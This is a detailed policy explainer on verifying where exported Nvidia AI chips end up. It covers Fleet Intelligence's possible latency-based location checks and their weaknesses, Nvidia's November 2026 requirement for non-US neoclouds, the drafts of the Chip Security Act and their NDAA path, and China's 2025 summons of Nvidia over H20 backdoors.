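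The Nvidia official described to Reuters a method that **tests a chip's location by measuring delay**. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) likewise reports that the system uses telemetry and "communications latency" to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's public documentation does not describe such a test.

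Suppose an operator secretly moves a B200 server from Johor to Shenzhen, leaves the compute zone set to "Johor", and sends all the server's traffic through a relay in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a landmark server in Singapore would receive the chip's signed reply at least 17 ms after sending a request, even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Kind of location | Where it comes from | What Nvidia has documented | Result for the moved server |
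|---|---|---|---|
| Compute zone | The customer enters it | The whole process | Johor |
| IP-based location | A lookup of the public IP address | The location field, but not how the service fills it | Probably Johor |
| Delay-based location | A timed reply from the chip | Nothing; the evidence is press statements | Too slow to rule out China |

The delay test is the only one of the three that the operator couldn't convincingly fake just by changing a label or rerouting traffic, though a slow reply wouldn't prove that the server was in Shenzhen.

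### Looking for the delay measurement

Nvidia's list of the data the agent collects, which it keeps up to date, has no field for delay or location. Neither does the source code documentation for version 1.2.1 of the agent, from April 2026. If the agent measured delay, some sign of it should appear in the list or the source code. Nvidia's *collector* (2026) page lists the categories of data that version 1.2.1 gathers for export: machine information, metrics, events, component data, attestation data and configuration settings.

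Each export also has a timestamp. In principle, Nvidia could estimate distance by comparing it with the time the data arrived, but the timestamp comes from the operator's machine. If that machine's clock were wrong by 10 ms, the estimate would be off by 3,000 km, assuming a one-way trip at the speed of light in a vacuum.

Two other entries resemble location checks but have other stated purposes. Version 1.5 of the service added "latency metrics" for incoming machine data, which the release notes describe as being for performance monitoring and troubleshooting. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page tells operators to ping one of the company's servers as a manual test of whether the machine can connect. The *Architecture* page describes the agent's work as finding the available components, collecting data from them, evaluating their health and publishing the results, with no location step.

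Nvidia's service could still measure delay without any help from the agent. The agent contacts Nvidia's servers every minute by default, and each new connection starts with a short exchange of messages that any server can time. Nvidia could combine those times with the IP address to estimate location, and this would not be visible in the agent's code. It would fit the official's account, in which the delay comes from ordinary communication with Nvidia's servers.

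How useful that would be depends on where the servers are, which the documentation doesn't specify. Kuala Lumpur is about 13,600 km from Nvidia's headquarters in California, farther than any part of China. If the only server were in California, even the fastest possible reply from Kuala Lumpur would take about 91 ms, which would leave all of China inside the circle. Nvidia would need servers in or near Southeast Asia to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from China by delay alone. It may have them, since a single internet address can lead to many servers around the world.

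Operators can configure the agent to send its traffic through a proxy, a machine that passes messages on, as companies often do for security reasons. The opening exchange of an ordinary connection would then take place between Nvidia's server and the proxy, so its timing would show how far away the proxy was, even if Nvidia's servers were better placed. To measure the distance to the chip, Nvidia would have to time something that only the chip can produce.

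The claim that Nvidia's software uses delay to estimate location therefore rests on what one unnamed official told Reuters before the release and on a brief later report. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't currently check which servers take part, what they time or how often the estimate is wrong.

### Why a verified chip could still be anywhere

The integrity check does not fill this gap, because it relies on a signature from the chip, which proves only that a particular genuine chip produced the evidence. The B200 server would pass the daily check in Shenzhen just as it did in Johor, since its keys and firmware are the same in both places.

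Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* page lists what an attestation result can contain: the hardware model, the device's identifier, the firmware version, the certificate's status, and whether the signature and nonce are valid. The result can also include the times it was issued and expires, which show how fresh it is but not how long a reply took. The machine's city and country are in a separate part of the record.

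A passing check next to "Malaysia" in the inventory means that Nvidia has verified the chip. The country comes from another source, and the chip does not sign it. Version 1.9 renamed the "integrity check" the "verification check", which makes it easier to mistake for location verification.

Timing without a signature doesn't show which machine replied. A cheap computer in Johor could answer a plain ping from Singapore in a millisecond or two while the GPUs were in Shenzhen. The signature and the timing therefore need to be part of the same exchange, as they are in the landmark method.

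Fleet Intelligence already has some of what delay-based location would require. It uses nonces, and Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can sign their evidence. Nvidia would have to add servers at known places and time the replies, or disclose that it already does so.

The existing check may also be too slow to time usefully, because it collects a full set of firmware measurements instead of signing a single number. Nvidia hasn't published how long this takes. If it took 50 ms, the strict upper limit on the chip's distance would grow by 7,500 km unless Nvidia could reliably subtract the delay. A shorter exchange designed for timing would work better and could run more than once a day. With daily checks, there is enough time between them to put a server on a plane to China.

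Customers can also download inventory reports digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature lets a regulator confirm that the report came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since. It covers the location along with everything else in the report but does not show that the location is correct, so a report that placed the Shenzhen server in Johor would still have a valid signature.

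## How did an optional tool become a condition for foreign cloud providers?

Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers when Nvidia released it in May 2026. By the end of November, Nvidia had announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. In the weeks before that announcement, the Commerce Department had put new limits on chip sales to Southeast Asia, and both houses of Congress had arranged to question Nvidia's chief executive.

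### The first requirement

According to Martin, Nvidia's launch post in May gave customers three reasons to sign up: seeing all their GPUs in one place, monitoring the machines' health and checking the chips' integrity with cryptography. A data center operator might want any of these for its own purposes. The reasons did not include proving a chip's location to the US government.

The first report of a requirement came almost six months later. On November 6, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg story that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The requirement was meant to give Nvidia another way to monitor where its chips were, as Washington grew more frustrated with smuggling through the region.

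A cloud company that refused to register would lose its chance at partner status, but it could presumably still get chips from a server builder or reseller.

### The remote-access rule

On November 15, BIS (2026) announced a rule for the same region to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent these chips abroad legally. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which applies immediately but which the agency can still revise.

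Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes two changes that affect Nvidia's cloud customers:

- **Chinese users.** Advanced chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
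- **Five more destinations.** Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to change hands within those countries. Qualifying sales to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

Fleet Intelligence is of little use for enforcing the restriction on Chinese users, because it collects data on where a server is and how busy it is, but not on who has rented it. A server in Johor could train a model for a company in Beijing while every location check correctly placed it in Johor.

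The tool is more relevant to the five destinations, which BIS considers unusually prone to diversion. A Malaysian neocloud that wants Nvidia chips now generally needs someone to get a license for them, so it has a reason to offer BIS evidence that the chips will stay in Malaysia. But BIS's announcement doesn't mention Fleet Intelligence or suggest that using it would help an application.

### The announcement of November 30

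Nvidia's November 30 press release has only three sentences about the tool. Nvidia "will require" Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers" so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the company looks forward to working with Congress and the administration against smuggling. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to check that products were where they should be.

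In the same release, Nvidia promised to apply the new remote-access rules worldwide. It also supported legislation to give those rules "statutory authorization", meaning a clear basis in a law passed by Congress.

Bloomberg described the package as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not publicly confirmed that it could meet a legal mandate for location checks, although Representative Bill Foster recalled that the company had privately told him it could.

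The timing suggests that political pressure was a major reason for the change. Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive only a week before the announcement. He had left the post earlier in November, after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang has since testified that he did not believe she was a spy and gave her no confidential information. The day after the announcement, House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

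### Who has to use it

The requirement names only one kind of customer:

| Company | Does it have to use Fleet Intelligence? |
|---|---|
| Neocloud based outside the United States | Yes |
| Southeast Asian cloud company seeking Nvidia partner status | Yes, according to Bloomberg |
| US-based neocloud with data centers abroad | Unclear |
| Hyperscaler (a very large cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft) | Not under this announcement |
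| Company that buys chips for its own use | Not under this announcement |
| Distributor or reseller | Not under this announcement |

Nvidia did not define "non-US", so it is unclear whether the requirement covers a California company that rents out servers in Johor. Stanciuc describes the requirement as applying to cloud providers outside the United States, and Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) refers to neoclouds established outside the country, but neither description resolves the question. BIS's exemption for the five countries depends on where a company has its headquarters. If Nvidia uses the same test, the California company would not have to enroll its servers, but a Malaysian competitor in Johor would.

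Resellers are probably a more serious omission. A smuggler can buy servers from a reseller without ever enrolling them or claiming to be a cloud provider. The requirement also would not have covered Hao Global, the company in the $160 million smuggling case, because it was in Texas.

Nvidia left out most of the practical terms even for the neoclouds it does cover. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date, no list of chip generations and no consequence for operators who decline. Voltgrid reasonably calls the tool a condition of buying, but Nvidia did not specify whether this applies only to new orders or also to machines that neoclouds already own. If it applies only to new orders, a neocloud could leave its existing servers unenrolled indefinitely.

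### What the 100,000 figure counts

The figure counts all the GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, not just those abroad, since American customers can use the service too. Some of the locations may be labels that operators typed in, so the figure is not a count of chips with confirmed locations.

Nvidia gave a round figure for the GPUs of all Fleet Intelligence customers combined, but Voltgrid notes that nobody can calculate what share of the fleet this represents because Nvidia did not say how many chips it has sold in total. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, which is more than Nvidia's figure for all those customers.

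### When a machine stops reporting

Nvidia has not explained what happens after Fleet Intelligence marks a machine as offline. The November announcement sets no deadline for reconnecting and assigns no one to investigate.

Suppose a neocloud in Johor enrolls 1,000 servers, and 50 of them stop reporting. The inventory can't show whether they broke down or went to a buyer in Shenzhen. Nvidia could ask for an explanation, send staff to look or refuse the next order, but it has not publicly committed to any of these.

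New servers pose a similar problem, because they can't report while they are still in their boxes. Nvidia could at least compare the serial numbers shipped to a neocloud with those enrolled, and ask about any that are missing. It would also need a time limit for setting up the machines, and probably a physical inspection of any that missed it, or an operator could keep claiming that the missing servers were still in storage.

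Because Nvidia presents the tool as an aid to BIS audits, the neocloud might also have to explain the gaps to an auditor. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive any of the data between audits. If BIS doesn't, months could pass before it learns that the 50 servers are missing.

### What Huang told the Senate

On December 3, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on export control oversight. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He added that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work together.

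*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang also said in his spoken answers that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept the technology. This is hard to reconcile with a requirement Nvidia had announced three days earlier. If a neocloud refuses, Nvidia can decline to sell to it. But if a country bans the software, every neocloud there would have to break either local law or Nvidia's terms, and Nvidia would have to choose between exempting them and giving up their business.

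Huang described the tool as a way to verify chips beyond Nvidia's immediate customers, where he thinks diversion happens. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey also asked about the people who rent computing power from Nvidia's customers, some of whom may have links to China's military. "Obviously they're not my customers," Huang replied, and called knowing the end users "a real problem".

The committee also wants to hear from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS. It has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. He would be better placed than Huang to explain whether BIS intends to rely on Nvidia's tool.

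### A supplier's condition and a legal duty

In his opening statement, Senator Tim Scott asked whether companies could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript. For now, the requirement to use Fleet Intelligence depends on Nvidia to oversee its customers.

A supplier's condition binds only the companies that agree to it, usually in exchange for benefits such as chips, technical support or partner status. If a neocloud agrees to run Fleet Intelligence and then removes it, Nvidia can stop supplying the company, withdraw its partner status or sue for breach of contract, but the government can't fine the neocloud just for removing the software. Nvidia can also grant exceptions or drop the condition, and it risks losing a customer whenever it enforces the condition strictly.

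The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal duty, which Nvidia could not waive for a favored customer. The duty would bind everyone the law covers, whether or not they agree, so it could apply to a company that bought from a reseller and never signed anything with Nvidia. Violators could face fines, prison or a ban on receiving US exports.

The private condition has some advantages. Nvidia can introduce it without waiting for Congress and apply it to sales that need no license. It can also change the terms quickly if the software turns out to have a flaw.

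The US government could also make a company's promise to use Fleet Intelligence legally binding. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up a hub in Malaysia in 2026. He told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use the software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He was less happy about the new rules, which he said put honest, already vetted customers through another layer of compliance. BIS can attach conditions to an export license. If it made enrollment one of them, a licensee that switched off the agent would violate export law and have to answer to the government as well as to Nvidia. The tool might then spread to companies that Nvidia's own requirement doesn't cover.

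Lying about the results can be illegal even without such a license condition. An operator who labels a server "Johor" after moving it to Shenzhen has deceived Nvidia. Giving that inventory report to a BIS auditor is a false statement to the government, which is itself an offense.

The data could create legal risks for Nvidia, too. If hundreds of a neocloud's servers stopped reporting soon after delivery, Nvidia would struggle to argue that the customer's next order raised no red flags under BIS guidance. This gives Nvidia a reason not to look too closely at the data on its dashboard, and the November announcement doesn't require it to.

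## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would order the Secretary of Commerce to require a way of detecting whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted. Its sponsors call it a location verification bill, but the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would also accept on-site inspections or a company's written assurance. The bill was not yet law as of December 4, 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed earlier that month to attach it to the annual defense bill but had not released the final text.

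### Two precursors

In January 2025, BIS under the Biden administration issued a rule that named delay-based checks for some data centers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still recommended export controls that would verify the location of advanced AI chips, according to Legis1, a political news service. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's Democratic cosponsors, said the recommendation aligned closely with the bill. The plan did not bind exporters, but it let Republicans present the bill as carrying out the president's policy, as Representative John Moolenaar does in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

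### The bill of May 2025

The Senate bill, S. 1705, led by Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, dates from May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the House bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. LegiPlex's *Chip Security Act* lists the two as companion bills, which let both chambers work on the same proposal.

The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the House text, would have given Commerce 180 days after enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered chip. Each chip would have needed these mechanisms before anyone exported it, reexported it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it to a new user within a foreign country. The requirement would therefore have applied to a Malaysian reseller's sale to a neocloud in Johor.

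The bill identified covered products by their export classification codes. PolicyRisk lists these as 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090 and 4A003.z, which cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Because the codes describe the product and not the buyer, the requirement would have applied even to sales that need no license, such as those to close allies.

The House bill defined a chip security mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. It did not define "location verification" or set a standard for how accurate or frequent checks had to be. A weekly GPS reading and a daily timed reply from a landmark server could both have qualified.

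License holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. This duty had the same 180-day deadline.

Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have had to finish a study of further mechanisms, including workload verification (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. If Commerce found any mechanism appropriate, it would have had two more years to require its use. These provisions could have led to much more intrusive controls than a location check.

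### The July draft's list of methods

A draft dated July 15, 2025, available as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), made the bill more specific and, for industry, considerably milder. It extended the 180-day deadlines to one year. It also gave examples of acceptable mechanisms:

1. Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
2. Periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries that all the chips are accounted for. Commerce would have to be satisfied that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them.
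3. Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
4. Other mechanisms that Commerce determines can verify a chip's location "with significant confidence".

The third is the delay-based method. The draft did not specify how many landmarks the method would need, where they should be or who would run them.

The second would favor American companies. Microsoft could certify the chips in its own data center in Johor, but a neighboring Malaysian neocloud would need one of the other methods, however well it guarded its servers.

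The draft also addressed fears that the law would lead to remote control of chips. It stated that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area), or anything else that might hinder a chip's functions or undermine its cybersecurity. The act also does not direct Commerce to require hardware-based location verification. This wording is weaker than a ban, because it would not stop Commerce from requiring a kill switch under some other power.

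Other changes also favored industry. Commerce could narrow the covered products to those marketed for AI data centers, and companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs would be exempt. The study of further mechanisms would cover incentives, such as faster license processing for chips with better security. Commerce would also have to compare American chips with competing foreign chips each year, and in some circumstances could waive the act's requirements if foreign chips were undermining the act's goals.

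### What the committee approved

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42-0, according to the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records the approval as "in the nature of a substitute", which means that the committee replaced the whole text of the original bill.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the approved text. The approved text keeps the list of methods, including pings through a landmark server, and one method is enough to comply. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible options. These attestations are statements by a company, like the certifications in the July draft, not the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs.

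The versions differ most in these respects:

| | May 2025 House bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Acceptable methods | Any kind of security mechanism | Audits, company certifications, pings or others | The same kinds of method |
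| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | The same | Failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| If Commerce finds a better mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It must require it | It may require it |

Some summaries still give the deadline as 180 days, including the one by Legis1, but that figure comes from the bill as introduced.

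The second row is probably the most important. The approved text's central requirement no longer mentions location verification, which is now only one item on the list of methods. Instead, a mechanism has to enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. Suppose a company sends a server to Johor and someone moves it to Bangkok without permission. The server would be in the wrong location under the May bill, but the approved text would not require the mechanism to detect the move unless Thailand were a destination of concern.

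The bill's supporters have tended to describe a stricter law than its text requires. The Office of Rep. Huizenga announced that the bill "requires advanced chip manufacturers to implement technical security measures", and Moolenaar praised it for "implementing location verification". Commerce could choose to do both, but it could also satisfy the text by sending people to count servers, with no technical measure in the chip.

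### "Feasible and appropriate"

Under all three versions, Commerce must require mechanisms "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". The approved text adds the qualification "to the maximum extent practicable".

The bill does not define "feasible" or "appropriate", so Commerce would have to make most of the decisions that determine how strict the law is:

- whether to require pings, inspections or company statements, or to let exporters choose;
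- how accurate a location check must be, and how often it must run;
- how many chips an inspector must count, and how much warning the site gets;
- how much confidence counts as "significant".

The phrase does limit Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, not on the day the rule takes effect. Commerce could not rely on this provision to require a better method invented six months after enactment. That method would have to wait for the later study of enhancements.

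The enactment date could cause trouble for delay-based checks. Prototypes exist, but no known network of landmarks for these checks covers Southeast Asia. Commerce could reasonably conclude that the technique is feasible because someone has tested it on H100s, or that it is infeasible because nobody could have used it across the region on the day of enactment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, would presumably favor the second conclusion, since it has called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

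Commerce would find it harder to conclude that nothing is feasible. BIS already inspects sites abroad, which shows that audits were feasible before enactment. The realistic minimum under the bill is therefore a program of periodic inspections, and Commerce could choose to add a landmark network.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which gives smugglers time to prepare. The bill would allow Commerce to make surprise visits but would not require them. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that this is a serious weakness.

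### When a check comes back empty

The approved text's reporting duty is stricter than that of the original May bill, under which a license holder had to report only if it received "credible information" that something was wrong. If 50 of a neocloud's 1,000 servers in Johor stopped responding, the license holder could argue that they had broken down and that it had no credible information about diversion.

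The approved text would require Commerce to issue a rule within a year. Under the rule, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. After that, they would have to report the 50 silent servers, and any server whose replies were always too slow to rule out China, even without evidence of smuggling.

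How quickly anyone would notice missing servers depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. With daily pings, the neocloud would notice within a day, but with one inspection a year, nobody might notice for months, because the mechanism would not fail until the inspector counted the servers.

In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a revised version of the bill to the House defense bill. Under this version, the final rule "may include" the reporting requirement, so Commerce could leave it out (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). A company whose servers disappeared from its monitoring system might then have no specific duty under the act to tell anyone.

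### The June 2026 amendment

Huizenga's amendment shows how the sponsor was revising the bill a few months after the committee vote. It keeps the one-year deadline and the four kinds of method, but replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce would send to Congress. Commerce would therefore have to require the mechanisms only to the extent that it had recommended them.

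The amendment explicitly allows different mechanisms for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion. For example, Commerce could require pings in Malaysia and accept company statements in Japan. The amendment would also let Commerce accept statements from non-US companies it considers reliable. But the rest of that clause still refers only to control by a US-headquartered company, so it is unclear whether a trusted Malaysian neocloud could use this option.

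The amendment again covers advanced chips and computers that fall under certain export classifications and are designed or marketed for data centers. It excludes ordinary CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic. It defines a destination of concern as any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country that Commerce adds.

The July draft said the act did not direct Commerce to require "hardware-based" location verification, which someone might have read as excluding methods that rely on a key inside the chip. The amendment refers instead to mechanisms that require physical changes to hardware. That wording would clearly allow a timed exchange that uses a key already in the chip.

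The duty applies only when chips are exported, reexported or transferred, so a server that arrived in Johor in 2025 would apparently fall outside it until someone sold it or moved it to another country. The amendment also excludes chips inside the United States. Hao Global took delivery in the United States before sending chips abroad, so the act would have required a mechanism only at the point of export, which the smugglers were trying to hide.

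### Few limits on the data

None of the available versions sets a maximum precision for location data, a limit on how often Commerce may collect it or a deadline for deleting it. The May 2025 bill would require Commerce to prioritize confidentiality when it introduces further mechanisms. The July draft adds cybersecurity risk to that instruction, and the June amendment has similar wording. In all three, the instruction applies to later enhancements, not to the first set of mechanisms.

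Commerce could also keep a record of where each covered chip is and who is using it. Under the July draft, it could demand information for this record only from people with a license or other export authorization. The June amendment would let it demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. That would include resellers, which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement does not cover.

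The record is also optional in the approved text. Rehman thinks it should be mandatory because it would help with enforcement now and perhaps with verifying a future treaty. A complete record would make it easier to notice that a batch of chips was missing. It would also attract hackers, since it would list the locations of a large share of the world's most valuable computers.

The June amendment contains two modest protections. It would apply existing export law's confidentiality provisions to the new program. It would also require the proposed regulations to explain how the rules work in countries with data privacy laws or laws that require data to stay in the country. The regulations would have to be flexible where those laws call for a different approach, so a host state that objects to sending location data abroad might be able to negotiate an inspection program instead.

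### Vague terms and weak enforcement

As introduced, the bill was open to two legal criticisms. The first is that its terms were too vague to produce good security. "Feasible and appropriate" could cover either a signed and timed reply or a GPS receiver, which a smuggler can fool cheaply. If Commerce picked a weak method, officials might believe they knew where the chips were while smugglers supplied false positions.

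Congress could fix this by making delay-based verification the default and requiring exporters to justify any alternative in writing. It could also require the mechanism to reveal tampering. The later texts at least list the delay-based method, but they treat it as equal to inspections and company statements instead of making it the default.

A reasonable argument for leaving Commerce this freedom is that a law specifying the technology could lock in a method that turned out to be inaccurate in Southeast Asia, and Congress is slow to amend its laws. But the same freedom would let a Commerce Department that disliked the mandate do very little.

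The other criticism concerns enforcement. The May 2025 bill required reporting but set no penalty for failing to report. It said only that Commerce could verify a chip's location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". The existing Export Control Reform Act punishes willful violations, but the bill did not clearly connect its requirements to those penalties. A company might also check as little as possible, because it is harder to prove that a violation was willful if the company never looked for the problem.

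The June amendment would largely close the gap in penalties by making any violation of the act, or of the rules and licenses issued under it, a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. A neocloud that disabled a required location check could face the same penalties as other violators of export law. The amendment would not solve the problem of companies that avoid looking for violations.

Funding is another weakness. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the approved bill would require the equivalent of 10 full-time BIS employees and cost about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, which Congress would have to provide separately. The work includes writing regulations, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Ten people could write a rule and read incident reports, but they could not inspect data centers across Southeast Asia, so a program based on audits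 would need more BIS staff or private auditors.

The same estimate puts the cost to companies below $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant private-sector mandate. It covers only the cost of giving Commerce information. It excludes the cost of security mechanisms to chip designers and cloud companies, because the budget office does not count those mechanisms as a mandate when they are conditions of an export license.

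### The defense bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other bills like to attach them to it. Huizenga tried this with the Chip Security Act in 2025 (Huizenga, 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the chip bill did not become law that year.

The 2026 attempt has gone much further. On July 15, the Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, named the same three. People sometimes treat them as rivals, but they do different things:

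| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require checks for diversion after chips leave the United States |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment |

Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls, signaled his support for the bills for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Scott gave his approval shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang.

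The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law with the other two, but both chambers still have to pass the defense bill and the president has to sign it. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

It is also unclear which version of the Chip Security Act the package will contain. Faisal describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce would still have a choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, described a stricter requirement, saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". None of the House texts since July 2025 would guarantee that.

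If the final text follows the schedule in Huizenga's June amendment and the president signs it in December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

- **July 2027:** Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress.
- **September 2027:** Commerce publishes proposed regulations.
- **December 2027:** The final rule and the first requirement are due.
- **December 2028:** Commerce completes its first study of enhanced mechanisms.
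- **December 2030:** Commerce's power to require the enhancements from that study runs out.

These are the latest permitted dates, and Commerce could act sooner.

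## What have China and chip-hosting countries objected to?

China's internet regulator publicly challenged Nvidia over location tracking in July 2025, months before news of Nvidia's location software came out. Malaysia and Singapore, which host many of the chips, have focused instead on export licenses, business with China, and how little Washington tells them about who is buying chips.

### The H20 summons

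On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The Trump administration had just lifted its restriction on selling the H20 in China.

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that serious security problems had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips. It said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. The regulator required Nvidia to provide an explanation and supporting documents. The notice did not name the experts or describe a specific flaw in the H20.

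A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the likely fines were small. Geopolitechs puts the maximum for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The same regulator began reviewing Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023 and announced less than two months later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The regulator had not opened such a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons.

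Geopolitechs considers the American location proposals the regulator's main reason for getting involved, and the timing is consistent with that. The White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification a week earlier. On August 5, a senior US official said the government was discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). But Chinese officials were also worried about foreign technology in general. On July 21, the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese-made chips.

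The regulator's claim about tracking had some basis. At least one group has demonstrated delay-based location verification using the H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that the key needed for location tracking is already built into Nvidia's processors, but the key alone doesn't reveal a chip's location. The regulator gave no evidence for its claim about remote shutdown beyond the unnamed experts it cited.

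### Pressure not to buy

Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, so the evidence for the notices is weaker than for the summons, which the regulator announced on its website.

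China may have had motives besides security for discouraging H20 purchases. Two US cabinet members, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had described the H20 as a "fourth-generation" chip whose sale could help limit the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese skepticism about the H20 rose sharply after those remarks. Discouraging purchases would also help Chinese chipmakers. It is therefore hard to tell how much the prospect of location tracking affected demand.

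China's response to Nvidia's own location software is less clear. TRT World's December 2025 coverage of the software described scrutiny in Beijing, but its only example was the regulator's earlier questioning of Nvidia. That same week, President Trump had said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, but analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

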